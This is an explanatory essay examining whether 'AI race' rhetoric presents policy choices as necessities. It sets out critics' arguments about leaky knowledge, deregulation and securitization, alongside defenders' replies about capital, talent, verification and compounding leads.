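# Critiques of AI race rhetoric: is the race a choice or a constraint?

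## What race talk is and what its critics object to

"AI race" is a common name for the competition among companies and countries to build artificial intelligence. The name implies a view of how that competition works, which the US government set out in the summer of 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The three officials who signed the introduction write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits, that America must win this race as it won the space race, and that the opportunity is "ours to seize, or to lose". They then call for dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers" in the way of private companies. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) describes the plan as a green light for industry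 to go as fast as it wants in the name of global competition.

Such talk rests on a race narrative, which describes AI development as a contest that someone will win and in which no participant can risk slowing down. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* summarizes Washington's version. On this view, the United States is in a decisive race with China for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people), and whoever gets there first keeps the advantage for good. Maximum acceleration, together with denying China chips, is therefore "the only rational play". Graylin thinks the competition is real but the strategy is mistaken. Critics commonly take this position, and mostly dispute the step from the race to the strategy. Defenders of the narrative answer that this step is sound, because competition constrains everyone in it,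 whatever words they use.

### Three things people call a race

Frontier firms, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete for customers, capital and a small pool of researchers. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today", referring to products. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and a leading critic of race talk, thinks this competition between companies is the only race to AGI that exists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him describing it as "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, likewise calls making AI tools largely a business competition, and would measure success by revenue and market share.

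American politicians usually use "the AI race" to mean the rivalry between the United States and China. The race has this meaning in the Action Plan and in President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) finds this usage in both parties, citing warnings about China from the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer.

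People who describe AI development as a race disagree about what winning means. For David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI adviser, it means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". For the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the survival of the free world is at stake. Both views appear in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sacks's goal is a reason to sell chips and software abroad, but no obvious reason to hurry towards the most powerful system imaginable. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly distinguishes military from economic victory, and compares the latter to securing oil. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races with China, including one to innovate and one to integrate AI into the economy.

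Military planners mean something narrower by a race. In an AI strategy memorandum for the US Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that armed forces would be racing each other in AI for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people intend) and asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This sense is closest to a true arms race, in which states build weapons in response to each other's. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, but they agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

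Speakers shift from one sense of "race" to another. Meta's best-known competitors are American, but in August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". This matters because a reason for haste in one contest may not be a reason in another. For example, an enemy's drones do not explain why a company had to release a chatbot in spring instead of autumn. The three contests do affect each other, though. Hegseth's memorandum describes the military race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", and all three contests draw on the same chips, models and researchers.

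### The vocabulary of traps

People who say they cannot slow down tend to have one of a handful of situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

The broadest is the collective-action problem, in which each party does what seems best for itself, and the result is one that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. For example, when one spectator at a football match stands up to see better, the people behind stand up too, and soon everyone is less comfortable and has the same view as before.

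In a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harsher case, each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two bakers on one street would both like Sundays off. If one closes, the other gains by opening and taking all the Sunday trade. If one opens, the other must open too or lose customers. So both open, divide the same customers between them, and get no day off. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects. Suppose two flatmates want to move a wardrobe that neither can lift alone. Each will gladly get up early to do it if the other does.

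A believable promise is enough to get the wardrobe moved, but each baker has a reason to break such a promise, so the bakers need something like a Sunday-closing law that changes what they gain by opening. Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these cases it resembles, and that depends on what each party stands to gain and lose.

Fear can lead to escalation even when nobody wants to gain anything. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Similarly, a householder might buy a large dog after a burglary, and a neighbour who feels threatened by it might buy a larger one.

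Race talk also appeals to the size of the prize, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Vladimir Putin put the idea bluntly when he said that the leading nation in AI will "become the ruler of the world", a remark that opens CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019). The modern form of the idea usually involves superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that such a system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, and of others who expect spies to erase any lead.

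Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line, because knowledge about AI leaks to competitors and keeps any of them from gaining a decisive advantage. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model too. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They also concede that AI able to improve itself might produce a lasting lead if the returns grew exponentially, but they doubt that the returns would.

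Structural risk comes from the incentives and circumstances around AI, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. The term comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the usual division into misuse and accidents covered only the last step in a causal chain. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that jumpy braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

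Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off. They think incentives can still be changed, by regulators and courts within a country and by rival states acting together. One of their examples of such cooperation is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. But someone did switch off the brake in the Uber case, and the word "structural" makes some people uneasy because it can seem to leave out that kind of responsibility. Rohin Shah, in a comment under the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that the word sounds to him as though no specific person or organization was in the wrong.

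Critics object to what they call naturalization, which means presenting something people chose, and could choose otherwise, as if it were a fact of nature. A landlord who tells a tenant that "rents are going up" is describing a decision as if it were out of anyone's control. But the landlord's costs may really have risen. Calling a statement naturalizing is a factual claim that the speaker had a choice, and that claim can be wrong.

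### Four claims and four replies

The critique of race talk contains four claims, and people often argue for one as if it carried the others along.

1. The parties had alternatives and still have them. Arbel and Tokson list cooperation on safety standards, measured pacing of frontier development and international agreements on military AI. A single firm or state can also practise unilateral restraint, which is slowing, delaying or withholding AI development without a matching promise from rivals, or offer a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if named others do so too.
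2. Race talk helps to cause racing. It may work as a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first and becomes true because people act on it, like the rumour that empties a sound bank. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold.
3. Race talk hides who is responsible. If "the race" demanded a decision, nobody in particular made it. Arbel and Tokson call the race "a convenient alibi" for labs that put safety low on the list.
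4. Race talk serves particular interests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use it strategically to ward off regulation, and Transformer adds government contracts and investment returns to the list of things it helps to win.

A defender of race talk can answer the claim that alternatives exist by distinguishing between having an option and having one that would change the outcome. Any firm could stop training models tomorrow, but if its rivals carried on, the world would get much the same systems a little later, from people the firm may trust less. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, made a national version of this argument in September 2026, when he said there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). The argument is strong against unilateral restraint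 but weaker against conditional commitments, under which a firm stops if its rivals do too. To reject those as well, the defender must argue that rivals would never agree or that nobody could check whether they were complying.

One reply to the claim that race talk causes competition is that the talk followed the competition. Two early critics, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, conceded part of this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), writing that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", such as the contest for scarce researchers and China's announced ambitions.

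Defenders of race talk attribute responsibility to the structure of the situation rather than to any one party. They argue that blaming one party explains little if the risk would stay the same whichever single party changed course. The replaceability argument applies similar reasoning to individuals, holding that doing a harmful thing makes no difference because someone else would do it anyway.

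Race talk can be true even if it serves the interests of the people who use it, as critics charge. Those interests also conflict. According to Transformer, Anthropic invoked the rivalry with China to ask for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by selling them to the world.

Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. A sincerely frightened person with nothing to gain can start a bank run, so talk can cause harm without serving the speaker's interests. A firm may have been free to wait even if talk never influenced anyone. Talk may also have helped start a race that now constrains the people in it. That combination is the most awkward for both camps, because the critics would be right about the past and the defenders, at least for now, about the present. The claims also require different evidence. Records of decisions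 and cases of restraint help show whether there were alternatives, the order of events helps show whether talk caused the race, and lobbying and money help show whose interests it served. Responsibility is partly a moral question, so records alone cannot settle it.

### Chronology

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
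- September 2017: Putin makes his "ruler of the world" remark.
- February 2018: Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper on race rhetoric appears.
- February 2019: President Trump signs the order behind the American AI Initiative.
- 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI calls for more military AI spending and tighter export controls.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
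- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023 and 2024: Washington adds further restrictions, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) records.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes the essay "Situational Awareness".
- November 2024: A US congressional commission on China recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI; DeepSeek releases its R1 model the same day.
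- 23 July 2025: The White House releases the AI Action Plan.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth issues the military AI strategy.
- March 2026: China releases its 15th Five-Year Plan, which mentions exploring paths to general AI.
- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on AI companies to slow down; OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk echo the call.
- September 2026: The US and Chinese presidents agree on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
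- 19 November 2026: Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appears.
- 20 November 2026: The US Treasury secretary announces a shared position on keeping humans involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

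## The critics' case: race talk presents choices as necessities

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey of the ways AI could cause disaster, nations and corporations first "feel they must" build AI rapidly in order to survive. A few lines later they "are forced to". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is a warning against racing, so the slip is probably an innocent one. But critics of race talk think that the step from the first phrase to the second needs an argument, because people who feel forced can be wrong. Their case, at its strongest, runs as follows:

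1. Companies and countries compete over AI and will go on doing so.
2. Competition alone does not settle what a competitor must do. Drug companies compete fiercely, and regulators still make them test their drugs.
3. To get from "we are competing" to "we cannot slow down", a speaker needs to add that someone will win, that the winner will keep the prize, and that safeguards cost more in lost ground than they save in averted harm.
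4. These additions are false, or at least nobody has shown that they are true.
5. Haste is therefore a policy that particular people chose when others were open to them.
6. The word "race" brings in the additions without argument, because a race has a finish line, one winner and no prize for stopping on the way.

*Conclusion:* Race talk presents a chosen policy as a necessity, and people who want the policy should have to defend it like any other.

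The first premise is common ground, and most of the dispute is about the fourth and fifth.

### From a dangerous story to a false one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished their paper in November 2017, two months after Putin's remark about ruling the world. It shared the best-paper award at an AI ethics conference the next year. They examined the dangers of both an actual race and the race narrative. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict between states.

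The race narrative can do harm even if nobody is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, suggests that once people think of AI research as a fierce competition instead of a shared project, ethical considerations look like "impediments" and researchers drop them. Similarly, Heather Roff wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2019) that describing the competition in military terms might lead states to adopt policies that escalate it and make war more likely.

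Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted other ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Ó hÉigeartaigh described an ideal world where AGI would be a globally cooperative venture and people everywhere would be convinced that they would share in the benefits. He asked what a joint development project might look like and what agreement on sharing the benefits would be good enough. He also worried about what would happen if someone won the race.

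Neither man denied that there was competition. The 2018 paper acknowledged the contest for researchers and China's ambitions, and the slides allow that a different dynamic might set in once AGI seemed close, perhaps one without room for many winners. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had taken a harder position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him saying that the narrative of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". The 2018 criticism, that the narrative is dangerous, would still hold if the race turned out to be real, but the later claim that it is a fiction would not.

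Indexes that rank countries by their AI "readiness" or "capacity" are a small example of how a story can put pressure on governments. Chatham House, the British think tank, examined several of them. One, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, gave equal weight to ten indicators, so having a national AI strategy counted as much as the rate of internet use. Seven of the ten came straight from other indexes. Several popular rankings relied on LinkedIn users' descriptions of their own skills. Many governments have nonetheless made climbing these tables a policy. A minister who must explain a fall from 12th place to 19th is under real pressure, a good part of it created by the people who compiled the table.

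### Would a lead be worth the haste?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that in a contest without a finish line, winning for good would require permanently disabling the loser. America would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. Arbel and Tokson write that officials should tell the public if this is what they mean by "winning".

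Short of that, they think a leader would soon lose its lead as rivals copied its work. Google published the design behind today's language models, the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Theft would speed up the copying, since AI companies guard their secrets less well than governments guard nuclear ones.

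Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up tends to pull its competitors along. If so, a leader who slows down should also slow its competitors somewhat, which weakens the claim that unilateral restraint achieves nothing. But this holds only to the extent that competitors rely on following the leader. By Arbel and Tokson's own account, OpenAI's o1 moved the contest from chips towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves and so would not have to stop when the leader did.

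Arbel and Tokson's commercial argument is that AI models have few network effects, which occur when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Telephones and social networks have them, and they help the first big company keep its lead. Many users of AI models switch to whatever is cheaper or more convenient, and a Google engineer wrote an internal memo entitled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Arbel and Tokson admit there are strong arguments on both sides about whether some company will find a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over its competitors.

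They also admit that an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating a modest benefit as though it overrode everything else. Governments weigh technological leadership against possible harm when they regulate prescription drugs, coal plants and cars. The race framing skips this weighing, they write, by treating deregulation "as necessary rather than as one policy option among several".

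In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law in China, accepts that AI raises real national security problems and asks whether deregulation solves them, rather than challenging the race metaphor. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any oversight could. This belief makes sense only if the lead gained lasts, oversight slows development a lot, and getting ahead without safeguards leaves the country safer on balance.

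Abiri thinks all three claims are false. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Companies report that well-designed rules streamline their work, and with clear rules they know what they will be liable for. As for safety, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation easier in the near term and to help small groups build biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, he expects it to result in companies deploying AGI that nobody can control. Each country that deregulates to get ahead leaves every country more exposed, which is what the paper's title refers to.

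The weakest part of the critics' case is the claim that oversight does little harm to competitiveness. Abiri notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and one review he cites found that these generally have small effects on competitiveness. But a limit on a factory's emissions is not much like an order to hold back a model for three months, in a field where the leading labs change places every few weeks. Reporting requirements may well do little harm, but people who talk about a race worry about delay, which the environmental studies hardly address.

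The shrinking gap also supports both sides of the argument. It suggests that nobody can keep a long lead, and that a leader who pauses for a few months may fall behind. How much that matters depends on what a country loses by being second for a while, which benchmark scores don't measure.

### What else the frame brings in

Other critics focus on the assumptions people make once they think of AI as a national contest. According to the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), officials came to see AI systems, and the companies that make them, "foremost as strategic national assets". A rule that hurts such a company then appears to hurt the nation. Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

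AI Now Institute has two good answers to this. In July 2021 President Biden issued an order on competition which declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". And while American lobbyists were warning that antitrust and privacy rules would hand victory to China, the Chinese government was getting tougher on its own champions, Alibaba and Tencent, and writing data protection laws. If regulation loses races, China was apparently trying to lose too. (AI Now does not claim that China's privacy laws are adequate or well enforced, only that they exist.)

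AI Now also found that race advocates contradict themselves when they contrast American free enterprise with China's command economy and then ask for American industrial policy. One such policy, the National AI Research Resource, was supposed to "democratize" AI by giving researchers access to computing power. AI Now expected the government to license much of that power from the same few large tech companies. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) use "securitization" for the broader pattern of justifying exceptional treatment for a technology by describing it as a security matter.

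*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) examines the racial content of the rhetoric, which most critics had barely mentioned. McInerney followed American coverage of the "AI arms race" in 2022 and 2023 and found two old ideas in it. One is the "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's theory that conflict after the Cold War would be between cultures. In July 2023, for example, a US Air Force general said American military AI would be more ethical because America is a Judeo-Christian society that has a moral compass, and "not everybody does". The other is the "Yellow Peril", the fear that Asian peoples will overrun the West. In the 1980s Americans directed it at Japan's car industry. In 1982 two laid-off Detroit car workers blamed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, for the loss of jobs and beat him to death.

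This helps to explain why many people find it obvious that China would never cooperate. If the other side belongs to an alien civilization, its hostility seems part of its nature, and there is no point in making it an offer. Still, a belief with ugly origins can be right. Somebody may distrust the Chinese government because of what it has done, and McInerney calls criticism of its authoritarianism legitimate. So the article gives readers a reason to check their distrust against the evidence, and perhaps to discount it a little, but it doesn't show whether that distrust is justified. It also has little bearing on the competition among American companies, since OpenAI's desire to beat Google can be explained without a theory of civilizations.

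In June 2026 a Cambridge University project published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), a collection of essays against the arms-race framing. The contributors disagree about how much of that framing to reject. Verity Harding, who led the project, thinks nations will inevitably compete over AI, but that calling this an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines middle powers such as Britain. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, who were special envoys for the 2025 Paris AI summit, reject the race framing altogether. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns that countries can lose influence if they grow complacent about new technology, which seems to support moving quickly.

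Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues that states can find themselves locked in a competition as much because of pressures at home as because of any real need abroad. A president who is afraid of looking weak before an election is under a kind of constraint, but it comes from voters and party rivals and may have little to do with what China does.

The same critics also object that the race frame includes only two players. According to a Bennett School of Public Policy essay (2026), it would be naive to dismiss the competition between America and China, but most of the world's people live elsewhere, in countries that are developing their own ways of governing AI while Western officials argue about who is ahead.

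### Wendt on how states become rivals

The broadest version of the critique is older than the AI debate. In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) argued that power politics between states does not follow from anarchy, the political science term for the absence of a world government to protect states from one another. Neorealists, whose leading figure was Kenneth Waltz, hold that it does, because anarchy means that each state has to look after itself, and this produces power politics and security dilemmas. If neorealists are right, a race between great powers for a powerful new technology needs no further explanation, and changing how people talk will not prevent it.

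Wendt begins by observing that anarchy and military strength predict very little on their own. British and Soviet missiles could both reach the United States, but only the Soviet ones frightened Americans. Canada and Cuba are both neighbours of the United States but feel quite differently about it. How a state responds to another depends on whether it sees a friend or an enemy, and Wendt argues that states learn this by dealing with each other. In his view, they also work out what they want partly by deciding who their neighbours are, so their interests are not fixed before they meet.

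States without a world government can therefore live together in different ways. If each state counts another's gain as its own loss, states infer one another's intentions from their weapons, and cooperation is nearly impossible. States that are indifferent to one another's security care how much they gain, not who gains more, and they can cooperate, though some will try to free ride. In a third arrangement, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all. Anarchy permits all three, so it cannot be what makes states fend for themselves. Wendt calls "self-help", in which every state looks after itself, an institution. Like a university, it exists because people know how to take part in it and keep doing so.

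On this view, two governments become rivals in AI partly through what they do to each other. When one imposes export controls, publishes a national plan to lead the world or gives speeches about dominance, the other infers its intentions from these actions and responds in a way that seems to confirm what the first believed.

Wendt accepts that today's states live in a competitive, self-help world and disputes only the explanation for it. He also says that institutions confront individuals as "more or less coercive social facts". People can recognize that an institution rests on shared habits of mind and still be bound by it. Similarly, states' practices can create a rivalry that no single government can end. In Waltz's earlier work, which Wendt prefers to Waltz's later theory, a single aggressive state driven by its own domestic politics can force all the others to respond in kind.

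E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* raises a further philosophical objection, to Wendt's story about a first meeting between two imaginary actors, "ego" and "alter". The story is supposed to start before any social life, but the review argues that it takes the actors as given. This matters less for AI because America and China already have decades of history. That history makes Wendt's account more useful for explaining how they reached their current position than how they might leave it.

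### Which alternatives critics have shown to exist

The critics' evidence for the fifth premise, that other policies were open, is good for some decisions and thin for others.

The critics' case is strongest on domestic policy. In 2025 Congress considered but did not enact a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Abiri records supporters warning that without the ban America would lose the AI arms race to China. People were already arguing for protecting national champions in 2021, and Biden's order that year rejected the argument. A second Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) essay describes the Trump administration as having "opted for" boosting Silicon Valley's leading companies while repeatedly reversing itself on trade restrictions. Those reversals suggest that it had a choice. In these cases the critics have shown that the race did not force governments to adopt particular policies.

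Arbel and Tokson count international agreements among the options that race talk hides, but no country can choose an agreement by itself. It can propose one, and the other side may not accept or comply. Critics who count a treaty among the available alternatives are assuming that the other side would do both.

Much of the argument about companies rests on a guess about what they would do if governments stopped talking about a race. Arbel and Tokson expect that labs would then balance safety and profit more carefully, if only to avoid liability. They also say that "normal competitive pressures would continue to hold". Those pressures are what a company means when it says it cannot wait, and they would exist even if China had never trained a model. The companies may have had room to wait, but showing that Congress had a choice does not establish that.

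The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. A nurse who says she can't come to dinner because she is working could skip her shift, but nobody accuses her of disguising a choice as a necessity, because everyone understands her to mean that the consequences would be too serious. Officials who say they cannot slow down may mean the same thing. If so, critics have to show that slowing down would be less harmful than it looks, not just that it is possible. The best of them try to, which is why the arguments about leaky knowledge and the burden of regulation matter more than the complaint about the metaphor. But the nurse can say what would happen if she missed her shift. It seems fair to ask a government that gives up a safety rule to say how many months of delay the rule would have caused and what China would have done in that time.

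### Can a loose metaphor still be right?

One objection is that the critics take the word "race" too literally. Someone who calls AI a race may mean only that rivals are moving fast and that it is bad to fall behind, not that there is a finish line. Several writers reject the label but still worry about the competition. Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace, agreed with Roff in the same issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI did not amount to a new arms race. She saw an older competition speeding up, and thought that a China bent on technological supremacy might threaten freedom of expression and self-government around the world. CNAS' *Killer Apps* also calls the arms-race narrative mistaken, though its subtitle is "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race".

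The objection is partly right. Critics sometimes write as if the lack of a finish line meant that nobody needs to hurry. Two supermarkets on the same street have no finish line either, but if one stops restocking its shelves, it will lose customers to the other. An endless contest may even be harder to leave than a race, because runners can rest when a race ends. The lack of a finish line does refute the claim that one great effort now will bring permanent safety. America's AI Action Plan relies on that idea when it compares AI with the space race, which ended, at least for most Americans, with the first Moon landing.

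One way to test a use of the race metaphor is to remove it and see whether the argument still works. "Our forces must adopt AI quickly, because an enemy with faster systems would win battles" doesn't depend on the metaphor. The argument may be wrong, but not because of the metaphor. "We must drop safety rules for chatbots because we are in a race" gives no reason for dropping the rules once the mention of a race is removed. The speaker would have to explain which rule to drop, how much time it takes to follow and who would benefit from the delay.

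Even if AI development is a race, how much it matters to come first is a separate question. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that it mattered enormously who built the atomic bomb first during the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made so much difference in the Cold War. The importance of winning an AI race therefore depends on whether AI will be a more important weapon than nuclear ones, and on whether America and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

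The oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two superpowers because the best models, computing power and concentrated talent matter so much. Arbel and Tokson see knowledge leaking widely from much the same industry. The two sides disagree about how long an advantage lasts, and they would still disagree if nobody used the word "race".

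## The reply: competition is real and limits what each party can do

The reply to the critics is that competition would continue even if everyone stopped saying "race". Anthropic would still want OpenAI's customers, and the US government still wouldn't know what China was building. On this view, a company or country that slows down alone loses a lot and gains little. Everyone in the contest may understand this and hate it, and each may still do best to keep going. In that case, new leaders would face the same pressures, and a new vocabulary would make even less difference.

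How convincing this reply is depends on which constraint its defenders cite. They point to money, staff, secrecy and the chance that a small lead will grow, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Money and customers

Frontier firms and the companies that build their data centres spend other people's money years before it earns anything. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), supposes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. At the top of that range, a 10 percent return would mean $900 billion of profit a year, which would require about $2.7 trillion of revenue. A company with such bills can't easily tell its lenders that it will sell nothing new for a year. Investors who expect the leader to take most of the market also have a reason to move their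 money to whoever is ahead.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, uses the histories of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that competition overrides good intentions. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that was meant to be free of any need to make money. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company because it had to raise capital to keep up with richer rivals. Several of its safety-minded employees later left and founded Anthropic, which started with safety research and then decided that it had to sell products too. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race, with a stock market listing on the way and talk of a $30 trillion market.

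Two organizations that set out to resist commercial pressure both gave in to it, which is good evidence that the pressure is strong. But they faced that pressure because they wanted to stay at the frontier. A small laboratory that studied other people's models would have needed far less capital. Staying at the frontier was still a choice, which Anthropic's founders defended by arguing that they could influence the industry from there.

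The critics' own evidence supports the reply's point about customers. If users switch models as readily as Arbel and Tokson say, a company that pauses may lose customers within weeks. But those customers could return just as easily, so a short pause might hurt a company for a few months without threatening its future. A company with large debts may not survive those months.

### Researchers

Ferguson thinks the elite engineers and data scientists in AI number in the hundreds. People that scarce can choose their employer, and presumably they want to work where the most advanced systems are. A firm that stopped building such systems would then lose its best staff to firms that hadn't, and would find it hard to start again.

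There is less evidence for this than one might expect, and some evidence suggests the opposite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

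Amodei has an interest in telling that recruiting story, and one resignation is weak evidence, but neither suggests that researchers leave a firm for being careful. They might well leave one that stopped training new models, since the work they came for would be gone. So the fear of losing staff is a better reason to oppose a complete stop than to oppose longer testing.

### What rivals can't see

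Governments also can't tell whether a rival has slowed down. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons depend on a narrow range of facilities that outsiders can observe, but military and civilian AI are often the same thing and are used throughout the economy. Inspectors checking whether a country was keeping a promise about AI would have to see its military secrets and its companies' commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI therefore falls into a "dead zone" for arms control.

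A government in this position may assume that its rival won't pause. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Vice President JD Vance had already warned that if America paused, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Amodei made a more careful version of the argument in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian states "would simply keep going", and that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a deal.

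These are good reasons to doubt that a simple promise would hold. But how hard it is to check on AI depends partly on what governments and firms do. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel, which would make military AI recognizable through special hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets.

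The problem is also much smaller among American companies than between America and China. US law could put inspectors in every American laboratory, so American firms need not be uncertain about one another even if they are uncertain about China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay before "Part 2", commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

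### When a small lead grows

A lead is valuable in most industries, but in AI it might become more valuable every month if AI does the research that produces the next AI.

Suppose, simplifying a lot, that capability is a single number and that two laboratories follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 19 percent more capable than the follower's. If AI researchers speed up the work until capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's systems eight times as capable.

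Aschenbrenner relies on this possibility in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of two or three years would matter as much as a lead of 20 or 30 years once did. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology a few decades better and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of months might be enough in a very fast take-off.

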